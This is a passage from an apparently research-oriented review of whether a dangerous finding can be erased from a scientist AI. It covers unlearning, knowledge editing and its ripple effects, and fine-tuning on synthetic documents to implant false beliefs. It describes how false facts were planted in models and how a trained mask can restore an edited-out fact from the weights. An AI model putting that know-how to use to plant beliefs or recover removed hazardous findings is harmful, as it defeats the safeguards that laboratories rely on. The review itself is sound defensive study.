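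In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues planted an error in one answer to see whether it would spread to the next. Participants imagined that a friend had mentioned one object in a photo, such as a lamp. They estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the photo was to contain an object beginning with W. Some versions of the question listed unlikely examples, such as a wheelbarrow or a windmill, before adding "or any other object starting with a W". The examples make no logical difference, but they lowered the average estimate across all the mentioned objects from about 50 to 31. Everyone then answered a second question, without examples, about objects beginning with W or F.

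Dasgupta reports that in the first experiment, with 84 people, the second estimate averaged 46 after the unlikely examples and 57 after the plain wording. Typical examples, such as a window or a wardrobe, raised the first estimate, but their effect on the second was weaker and was significant in only one of two analyses.

The second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether participants were simply repeating a high or low number. The correlation between their two answers was 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and 0.15 when they did not, whereas simple repetition should have produced an equally strong effect in both cases. Participants also had to remember three digits during one of the questions. The error carried over more strongly when they did this during the first question, which suggests that they had stored a summary of their reasoning rather than the individual objects they had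 thought of.

In the third experiment, 100 people answered the second question about a photo containing a different object. The error from typical examples carried over when the two objects tend to appear in similar scenes, such as a chair and a book. It did not clearly carry over for a chair and a road, but the difference between these conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Reusing summaries makes deletion harder. A person can leave out the wheelbarrow and estimate again if they remember every object they considered, but not if they remember only the final number, because they can't tell how much the wheelbarrow contributed to it.

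### Explanations that survive discredited evidence

The participants in those studies had no reason to withdraw anything. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people evidence and then told them it was fictitious. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw each man's answers to a risk-taking test. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half.

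In the first experiment, with 70 students, those who saw the cases also wrote an explanation of the relationship they had found. The experimenters then told most of them that the evidence was invented and that nobody knew the true relationship. The students' beliefs weakened only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Beliefs survived better among students who wrote a general causal account, such as that firefighters must take risks to save lives, than among those who merely restated the two cases.

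The second experiment, which used data from 60 students, directly tested the effect of explaining. The table shows the percentage of risky answers the students expected from superior firefighters on new test questions, minus the percentage they expected from inferior ones.

| Group | Saw a successful risk-taker | Saw a successful cautious man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the evidence was false | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
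| Wrote an explanation, then told | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, with no explanation written | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

About 84% of the original difference remained among the students who had written an explanation, and about 45% among those who had not. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation continues to make its conclusion seem likely after the evidence that prompted it is gone. They compare this to a scientist who has explained why early humans might have lived in a region and still believes they did after the fossil evidence is discredited.

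They add that persistence can be reasonable, because bad evidence might lead someone to notice a real mechanism or remember good evidence they had overlooked. A laboratory would need to distinguish this independent support from the effects of E. Such support cannot fully account for the experiment, however, because random assignment led the two groups to opposite conclusions about the same relationship.

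In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. These readers still blamed the paint and gas more often than a control group whose messages had never mentioned them. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, put the original effect at about 1.5 standard deviations and reproduced it with 44 French speakers. They also discuss an earlier attempt in which the control group's correction mentioned the paint and gas, and the two groups blamed these materials about equally often. One interpretation is that mentioning a cause is enough to suggest it, even when the message denies it. A laboratory should therefore be careful about training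 on a deletion notice that names the finding.

Johnson and Seifert found that giving readers another cause for the fire reduced the effect. This suggests that people keep using a discredited explanation partly because they have no other explanation for the event. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one, although it should have left less time for inferences to build up. That counts against the explanation that people cannot trace and correct all the inferences they made before the correction. A scientist AI that loses E but keeps the follow-up result F could likewise keep using H, since it would still have to explain F and H would be the most familiar explanation.

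People are only a rough guide to machines here, because the participants still remembered the discredited reports, whereas a laboratory can remove a record completely. Current language models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon an answer that is still correct. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models on tasks that included choosing the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. After a model answered, the experimenters withdrew the priority. Sometimes the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

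The models always answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Two tests of logical reasoning showed a similar pattern, but on a test of tracking events over time, models answering without written reasoning did slightly worse when the answer should have changed. A scientist AI that tended to change answers it should have kept might lose its justified confidence in A when told to disregard E, even if an older experiment also supported A. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the models to handle withdrawals, which made them much more accurate on the kind of task they had trained on but helped less on other kinds. The researchers withdrew evidence only within a conversation, where the original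 text remained visible, and did not try to remove it from a model's weights.

### Withdrawing data from an approximate posterior

Variational inference is a common way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to calculate. The method chooses a manageable family of distributions, such as bell curves, and finds the member closest to the true posterior. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, adapt it to remove data. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $D$ the full dataset, $D_e$ the data to erase and $D_r$ the remaining data. If the two parts of the data are independent given $\theta$, the target is

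$$p(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(D_e \mid \theta)}.$$

This is the same division that withdrew E in the running example, applied to the parameters of a whole model. When it is too hard to carry out exactly, the method searches for a distribution $q$ that minimises the evidence upper bound:

$$\mathcal{U}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D_e \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\right].$$

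The first term is the average log-probability that the model gives to the erased data, so reducing it makes those data less probable under the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the posterior the model started with. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{U}$ equals a constant plus the divergence of $q$ from the target, so $\mathcal{U}$ is smallest when $q$ equals the target, which is the posterior given only the remaining data.

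The running example shows why both terms are necessary. With E in the data, H has a probability of 0.5. The first term alone would push H to 0, because that makes E as unlikely as possible. The system would then hold a strong belief against H that no evidence supports. With both terms and natural logarithms, $\mathcal{U}$ is −1.20 if H stays at 0.5, −1.61 if H falls to 0 and −1.71 if H falls to 0.1. The lowest value is at 0.1, the probability of H before the experiment.

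This calculation starts from the exact posterior, but a model trained by variational inference has only an approximation. Dividing by the likelihood of the erased data can greatly magnify a small error in that approximation. Suppose E were much stronger evidence, with a probability of 0.9 if H is real and 0.0009 if it is not. Learning E would raise the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.991. Suppose the approximation gave 0.999 instead, an error of less than one percentage point. Withdrawing E would divide the odds by 1,000, from 999 to about 1, so H would end up at about 0.5 instead of 0.1. Decisive findings are therefore the hardest to withdraw from an approximate posterior, and a hazardous finding may well be decisive.

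Nguyen and colleagues expect the largest errors where the approximation gives very low probabilities. Variational inference tends to be overconfident, so it can nearly rule out values that the true posterior still allows. Training also relies on random samples from the approximation, which seldom include its low-probability values. One of their remedies is to skip the withdrawal wherever the approximation falls below a chosen fraction of its peak. In the example with strong evidence, a 1% threshold would leave "not H" at 0.001 and H near 0.999. This remedy can therefore prevent the system from restoring a hypothesis that the deleted finding had almost ruled out. Their other remedy measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which makes the new distribution less likely to rule out values that the target allows.

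They compared both methods with retraining in four main experiments:

- On an artificial dataset with two classes of points, the evidence upper bound without a threshold overcorrected. The model became confident that the region of the erased points, which came mostly from one class, belonged to the other. The reversed divergence worked well without a threshold.
- On 1,372 banknote records, with 412 erased at random, both methods did poorly when bell curves represented the posterior. They did well with a more flexible family of distributions.
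- On 60,000 images of clothing, with 10,000 erased, the model produced by the reversed divergence gave the same prediction as the retrained model on 99.34% of test images. On 99.22% it matched both the retrained model and the original one, so there was almost nothing to correct.
- On about 2 million flight records, with 100,000 erased, the original model's divergence from the retrained one was 4,344. Without a threshold, the evidence upper bound reduced this to 2,630 and the reversed divergence to 455.

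The flight result is encouraging because the reversed divergence removed about 90% of the gap without retraining. But in the banknote and clothing experiments, erasing random records barely changed the model's predictions because so many similar records remained. Erasing a single finding that had changed the system's view of a mechanism would be a harder test. The method also works with a probability distribution over parameters, and in the clothing experiment Nguyen and colleagues applied it to only 650 weights in the network's last layer.

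### An Explainer that still suggests the mechanism

In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer proposes statements such as H for the Predictor to assess, and it could acquire this kind of habit. Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer to save computation, not to decide what is true. If the laboratory retrains only the Predictor without E and keeps the old Explainer, the Explainer may still propose H at every opportunity. The new Predictor could correctly give H a probability of 0.1 and A a probability of 0.17, so a test that checked only probabilities would not detect the Explainer's habit.

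The old Explainer could still reveal the mechanism, because the system can return the proposed statements to the user along with its answer. A user who asks about A and then about B, and sees H proposed both times, learns which mechanism to investigate. The Explainer's suggestions also determine which unobserved statements the Predictor is trained on, so the old Explainer would keep steering the new Predictor's training toward H.

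Variational unlearning would be difficult to apply here because it requires the probability of the erased data under each possible setting of the weights, and the Explainer's weights don't define a probability for E. E influenced those weights indirectly, by increasing the success of explanations that used H. The laboratory would have to identify and erase those explanations, or train a new Explainer from scratch along with the Predictor.

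Even then, saved explanations could bring H back. If an explanation asserting H were added to a later dataset as a source's claim, the Explainer would have to consider whether the claim was true, and H would again be among its suggestions.

A direct test would compare the Explainer after the deletion with one from a never-saw model. The experimenter would ask both the same questions about A and B many times and count how often each proposed H. If older science already pointed to H, the never-saw model would be expected to propose it sometimes, so only a higher rate from the Explainer after the deletion would suggest that the habit had survived. None of the experiments described above made this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues removed training data from models that had not trained on their own explanations, and Park and colleagues withdrew evidence from conversations, not from a model's weights.

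## Editing experiments: how far one changed fact spreads

Researchers can test how far a finding spreads through a model's weights by adding one and seeing what else changes. Model editing uses a small, targeted update to change one fact in a trained model. The changes in other facts that follow, or should follow, are called ripple effects. Most of these experiments never try to remove the fact again, so they cover only the first part of the laboratory's problem.

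### How an edit changes the weights

Researchers who study knowledge editing usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "FC Barcelona". An edit replaces the object, here with "Inter Miami". Park and Jo (2026) explain the most common approach, locate-then-edit, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

The first step is to find where the model recalls the fact. Each layer of a typical language model contains attention, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. The researchers add random noise to the subject's name until the model can no longer answer correctly. They then restore the original internal values in one place at a time. The values that bring back the right answer are mostly in the feed-forward networks of the early and middle layers, at the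 last token of the subject's name. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The method then treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of those networks as a lookup table. A key $k$ represents the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value $v$, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. The method searches for a new value $v^*$ that makes "Inter Miami" as probable as possible, and adds a change $\Delta$ to the weights so that

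$$(W + \Delta)k \approx v^*.$$

ROME, a method from 2022, edits a fact by changing the weights in a single layer. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once. A third method, MEND, trains a separate network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local one.

In the basic version of locate-then-edit, the search for $v^*$ optimizes only for the new answer. It doesn't take into account Messi's league or the country he lives in, so those answers change only if the model happens to retrieve them through the altered weights.

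### Six questions about Prince's siblings

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure how well an edit spreads. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then applies six criteria:

- Logical generalisation: Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
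- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Carminowe should now be a sibling of the label's founder.
- Subject aliasing: Carminowe should also be a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", which is Prince's full name.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

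Cohen and colleagues say the benchmark has 5,000 edits, but the groups they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on language models from that period, though not in every combination. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, and would be lower without the aliasing questions, on which every method scored at least 86.8%. The table gives the GPT-2 results for four of the criteria, as percentages averaged over the three groups of facts.

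| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The last column shows that the edits often damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Popular subjects, which have more related facts, were especially hard to update consistently. On the model GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for logical generalisation with random subjects and 5.5% with popular ones.

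Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the LLaMA model's failures after it was edited with ROME. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest, so a failure did not usually mean that the model had kept its old belief.

The most successful method was to start the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, then ask the question, without changing the model's weights. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. The researchers also tried it on GPT-3, the largest of the five models in the study, whose weights they could not edit. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% across the three groups of facts, but it scored only about a third on logical generalisation for recent and popular facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

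All these scores come from favourable cases. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, which left 29% of the questions for GPT-2 and recent facts. This selection makes sense for studying spread, since a model can't combine a new fact with one it never knew, but the scores therefore don't measure how often an arbitrary edit would spread correctly.

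### A comparison with an exact Bayesian reasoner

RippleEdits tests consequences that must be true if the edit is true. A finding like E only makes other things more or less likely, and it is often hard to say by how much. For example, it is hard to say how much more likely a new species is to be venomous once biologists learn that it is a vertebrate. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* by creating an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities.

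The researchers took names and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and specified five links between relations. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. The researchers used these to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 true facts. They added noise, so the text sometimes named a different school or occupation for the same person, but the true answer was always the most common. Some sentences also joined facts with "and" or "or", negated them, or labelled them true or false. The researchers then trained a language model with 83 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on this text until it could reproduce more than 90% of the facts.

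A separate Bayesian model learned from the same text by counting. If the text gives object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$ a total of $c_o$ times, the Bayesian model's probability for $o$ is

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + c_{o'})}.$$

For a linked fact such as a person's occupation, it averages over the schools they might have attended:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

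An edit counts as 1,000 new observations of the new fact, or as the smallest number that raises its probability to at least 0.95. Suppose the text contains 20 statements that someone attended school X, and an edit adds 1,000 observations that they attended school Y. If we ignore the extra 1 in each count, the probability of Y becomes about 0.98. If 5% of people from X and 70% of people from Y are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician rises from 0.05 to about 0.69, even though the edit adds no information about their occupation.

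The researchers then made 5,000 test edits to the language model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Earlier work had found LoRA competitive with ROME. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University. In the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not make the corresponding change to her occupation. The edit did not carry over even to the same sentence followed by the words "is true".

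The next table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a linked question. "Correct" means the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's, and "error" is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Linked fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
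| Edited relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Linked relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The simplest explanation for the fall from 97% to 1% is that the right answer changed but the language model kept its old one. In the running example, this would be like a system becoming certain of E but leaving H at 0.1 and A at 0.17.

Over all 5,000 edits, accuracy on linked facts fell only from 93% to 76%, and the error rose from 0.24 to 0.27. Most edits should have left the most likely linked answer unchanged, so a model that never updated it would still do well. A benchmark would miss most of the failure if it did not separately score the edits that should change that answer.

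It's less clear what caused the failure. The editing method may not be entirely to blame, because the model's probabilities already violated basic rules of logic before anyone edited it. Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, and they point out that their model is small and lacks some of the basic logical abilities of larger ones, so editing might work better in a larger model. The model may also never have learned the links between facts. It could have memorised each person's occupation separately, without learning that people from a particular university tend to become politicians. In that case, editing a person's university would not change the occupation the model predicts for them.

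Hase and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect weak spread. Language models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, and nothing in that training requires them to revise old beliefs when new information arrives. A few more training steps on one sentence are therefore unlikely to trigger belief revision.

### Facts that move together for the wrong reasons

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that an edit spreads between facts that the model stores in similar parameters, whether or not logic connects them. They measure this with gradients. The gradient of a fact lists how much a small change in each weight would raise the probability of the model's answer. If $g_x$ is the gradient for the edited fact and $g_y$ the gradient for another fact, their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the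 two:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert g_y\rVert}.$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ changes the probability of the other answer by about $\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y$. Both answers become more likely if the gradients point the same way, but the other answer's probability barely changes if they are at right angles. ROME and MEMIT don't take simple steps like this, so it was unclear whether the measure would predict anything for them.

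On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, Qin and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.85 between GradSim, a measure of gradient similarity, and how well the edit had spread. The correlation appeared with both ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Qin and colleagues did not establish that similar gradients cause the spread.

The account also explains some odd failures. In their main example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria:

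- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited model also answers "Syria". The statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" in one raises it in the other.
- Asked which language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer's gradient is closer to that of the edited fact than the right answer's is.
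- An edit in English may fail to appear when someone asks the same question in Chinese, or the other way round. The gradients for the two languages have almost no similarity.

The negation example had very high similarity, so it doesn't fit Qin and colleagues' summary of these failures as cases of low similarity. High similarity seems to predict that a change will carry over, even when it should not.

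Later work suggests that GradSim predicts the spread of an edit less well when the facts come from different fields. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, assembled 11,427 facts and looked for unintended changes, such as an edit about politics altering an answer about music. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one control fact, and tested five editing methods. The rank correlation between GradSim and the size of the change in the control fact ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Their own measure, CLaRE, which compares the model's internal representations of the two facts at a single layer, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.92.

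These correlations measure how far an answer moved, not whether it moved in the right direction. Baser and colleagues also chose their pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to make correlations look stronger. Still, the results support the idea that an edit disturbs whatever the model represents similarly to the edited fact.

### Damage up to five steps away

Most of this work used locate-then-edit methods on older models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, studied fine-tuning in four recent Qwen and Gemma models with 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. They built a network of 432,562 facts and connected two facts if they mentioned the same person, place or thing, so connected facts do not necessarily imply one another.

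For each update, the researchers replaced a true answer with a false one, such as changing the capital of France to Lyon. They trained the model on 150 questions and answers about the new fact, mixed with 500 about other subjects to limit side effects. They then tested it on facts up to five connections away that it had answered correctly before the update. It got some wrong at every distance. It was most likely to get a fact wrong if the answer appears in many other facts, and updates to such facts generally did more damage elsewhere.

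The researchers checked whether the models were just confusing similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. About 63% of answers went wrong when the names were very similar, but less than 1% of the roughly 139,000 pairs had names that similar. When the names had little in common, about 35% of answers still went wrong.

The errors persisted over longer distances in the larger models, and the smallest model was the most resistant. Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME's ripple scores improved with model size. The two results are compatible, since a change could spread further in a larger model, both to facts that should change and to facts that shouldn't. However, the studies used different models and editing methods.

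### The old answer can survive underneath

Edits made with ROME and MEMIT may spread poorly partly because they do not remove the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by setting selected weights in an edited layer to zero. For each combination of model and editing method, they trained one pattern of zeros, called a mask, on 3,000 edits and then applied it to edits of other facts. They counted an edit as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the new one.

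The six masks, one for each combination of three models and two methods, removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer and reversed 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. Applying a mask during editing instead lowered the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit adds a very strong signal, which later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact. They argue that related answers fail to change because the original fact remains in the network. The mask experiment clearly shows that the original answer can return, but it is weaker evidence about related answers, because the researchers did not test whether removing the original fact would make an edit spread better.

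If a laboratory used ROME to replace the true result E with a harmless false one, someone with the edited weights might still recover E by training a mask on edits to other facts. They wouldn't need to know anything about E in advance. Recovering E this way would show that the edit had left a trace of it, but wouldn't be evidence that E had spread to H.

### Comparing methods on the same edits

Comparisons between editing methods are often unreliable because each method is tested on different edits. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) used the same 100 RippleEdits subjects for every method and checked that each edit had taken effect. The retrieval method looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt. WISE stores edits in a side memory added to the model, while AlphaEdit and ROME change the original weights.

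| Method | GPT-J overall | GPT-J, wanted changes | GPT-J, facts kept | Qwen2.5 overall | Qwen2.5, wanted changes | Qwen2.5, facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.396 | 0.457 | 0.276 | 0.438 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.343 | 0.477 | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.141 | 0.170 | 0.082 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.093 |
| ROME | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.165 | 0.107 |
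| No edit | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.170 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.372 |

Retrieval scored best overall on both models, ahead of every weight-editing method and Singh's own system. On GPT-J, WISE made slightly more of the wanted changes than retrieval but preserved far fewer of the other facts. WISE was also tested under different conditions, because its edits accumulated while the other methods started afresh each time. On Qwen2.5, ROME scored slightly below the unedited model overall, because the facts it damaged outweighed the changes it got right.

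The last row is a baseline for the others. Before any editing, Qwen2.5 answered only 37% of the "facts kept" questions correctly, so editing did not cause all the errors in the other rows.

Other researchers report much higher scores for the same methods. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the editors correctly changed 62.5% of the answers that should have changed, but lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. ROME made 60% of the wanted changes in their test and 17% in Singh's, on the same model and benchmark. The two studies chose and scored their questions differently, so ROME's score depends partly on the test.

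Huang and colleagues also developed an editor called JNO, which plans changes to a group of related facts together. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 72.1% for logical generalisation and 72.4% for relation specificity, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best earlier methods. JNO skips edits it predicts will go badly, but the researchers included the skipped edits in the scores, which avoids the selection problem in the 2023 study.

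In this comparison, however, every editor received a list of related facts to change along with the main one. High scores therefore show that researchers can install a fact together with consequences they have already worked out, not that the fact spreads to those consequences by itself.

Singh found two further problems in this literature. One setting in a common editing toolkit restores the original weights before the researcher tests the model. Anyone who overlooked this would be testing the unedited model and might conclude that the edit had not spread. Singh also examined 1,689 questions from three other editing datasets and found none that a model had to ignore the edit to answer correctly. Such a test doesn't penalize a method that asserts the new fact in response to every question.

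### Drawing the consequences when someone asks

A model can use E as evidence for H without having updated H in its weights, because it can work out the connection while answering. This is probably why a fact in the prompt spreads better than an edit, since the model can combine that fact with whatever else it knows.

In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to get models to apply a new fact to related questions by adding worked examples to the prompt. Each example stated a new fact, asked a question that depended on it, and went through the steps to the answer. On RippleEdits, Vicuna-7B scored 89.8% with these examples, 82.0% when the prompt only stated the new fact, and 68.7% with ROME. With a bare instruction to "think step by step", it scored only 43.2%. The older GPT-J scored 47.5% with the worked examples, slightly below its scores with ROME and MEMIT, so the benefit depends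 on how well the model can reason.

Reasoning can also help a model use edited facts stored inside it. *EngramEdit* (2026) tests a method for changing facts in a memory component, using edits from 3,000 cases that require several linked facts. When the model reasons step by step, each intermediate step can retrieve an updated fact for the next step to use. The method still outperformed other editing methods on questions that needed four linked facts.

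Reasoning doesn't repair every edit. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that handle images as well as text and write out their reasoning before answering. It finds that existing editing methods fail on these models in three ways, because researchers designed the methods for models that answer directly. A test of such a model has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

### If the edited fact were a dangerous finding

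If a laboratory used a small edit to add E to a language model, the model's probabilities for H, A and B would probably change less than they should. This would make some of the later clean-up easier. Someone who questioned the model about A and B after E was removed could infer little about E, because those probabilities would have stayed close to their original values.

An outsider with an older copy of the model might still find other signs of the edit by checking which unrelated answers had changed. Edits tend to disturb facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one, so the pattern of changes might hint at what the laboratory had edited. None of these studies tried to recover an edited fact this way, and the pattern would be a much less direct clue than a raised probability for H.

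A changed fact should spread more strongly in a scientist AI than in these editing experiments. The 2025 design trains its inference machine on examples from theories that E has already reweighted, so A and B would change much as they would if an editor had supplied the consequences along with the fact. Even an ordinary language model usually learns from many documents rather than from a single edited sentence.

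Real findings are also more complicated than the facts in these tests. Park and Jo report that almost all the answers in CounterFact, a standard editing dataset, are one token long. They tested longer answers on several models. On Llama 3, edits succeeded 98% of the time with one-token answers and 89% with four-token answers. On LLaDA, which generates text by filling in blanks in any order, success with the uncorrected method fell from 92% to 27%. Describing a laboratory result, including the material, procedure and measurement, would take many more than four tokens.

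Weak spread offers little protection while the model can still use E. A model that gives H its old probability in a quick answer may still reach H if a user asks it to reason from E. Before deciding that E has not spread, the laboratory should therefore test H, A and B both with quick answers and by asking the model to reason from E. Removing E may be enough if the model reaches H only by reasoning from E, but if the probability of H has already risen in quick answers, the laboratory will also have to deal with H as a derived belief.

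## Training experiments: what models infer from new documents and scattered data

A scientist AI would normally learn a result by training on documents and data, which is much less targeted than editing one fact. Researchers study this kind of learning by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, then asking it questions that the training text does not directly answer.

The new information can change other answers in two ways. In inferential spread, the model infers a consequence, such as when learning E raises the probability it gives to H. In associative spread, the new information changes answers it has no bearing on. For example, a model trained on a sentence about an unusual colour may start using that colour to describe sand. These studies rarely delete the information afterwards, so they can show how far a finding spreads but not whether deleting it would undo the spread.

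### Thousands of documents about one false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can absorb a false fact. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generates specific examples, then writes them and revises them once. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 false facts, including that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F.

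The researchers compared the results with two methods that need less compute: placing a persuasive set of instructions before the conversation, and applying AlphaEdit to every claim in the description, one sentence at a time.

The researchers tested whether the fact affected the cake model's answers on related tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also tested whether the model would still rely on the fact when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

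The documents and the instructions both affected answers to indirect questions. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often installing one aspect of the fact without the rest. Under pressure, models given only instructions often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it. Extra reasoning made little difference. Another model, Qwen3-32B, switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

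The documents instilled plausible false claims most deeply. They worked well for a false report that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a rival tour, but less well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the same model to criticise a text stating the law, it identified the law as false.

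Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts these had replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model that had learned 20 false and 20 true facts, detected most of the false ones, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. A real hazardous finding would resemble the facts the probe missed, because the finding would be plausible and the model would have learned nothing that contradicted it.

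*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. The gravity model clearly holds its belief only in some contexts. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for the other facts. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it gave the fact up when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, but the models trained on documents generally did not.

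The spread to indirect questions may be partly recall, because the descriptions used to generate the documents already included some implications of each fact. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, keeping the total the same, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Implanting a fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A single laboratory record would therefore probably spread much less than these facts did, unless the system then generated many training examples that depended on it, as the 2025 Scientist AI design would.

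The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in the most absurd facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. A laboratory that kept the report of E in its training data and marked it as withdrawn could not rely on the label to stop the system from learning E.

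### Naming a city from its distances

Removing every document that states E may not stop a system from inferring E using the remaining documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* by scattering hints about each harmless fact across many training documents.

In the best-known of their five tasks, they gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict its distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document identifies the city, but each distance places it on a circle around a known city, and several circles meet at one point. The researchers trained ten models, each on five hidden cities with about 5,000 examples per city.

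When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to pick out a typical food of the hidden city's country from among foods of neighbouring countries. They put a 57% probability on the right food, without writing out any reasoning.

The other four tasks hid different kinds of information:

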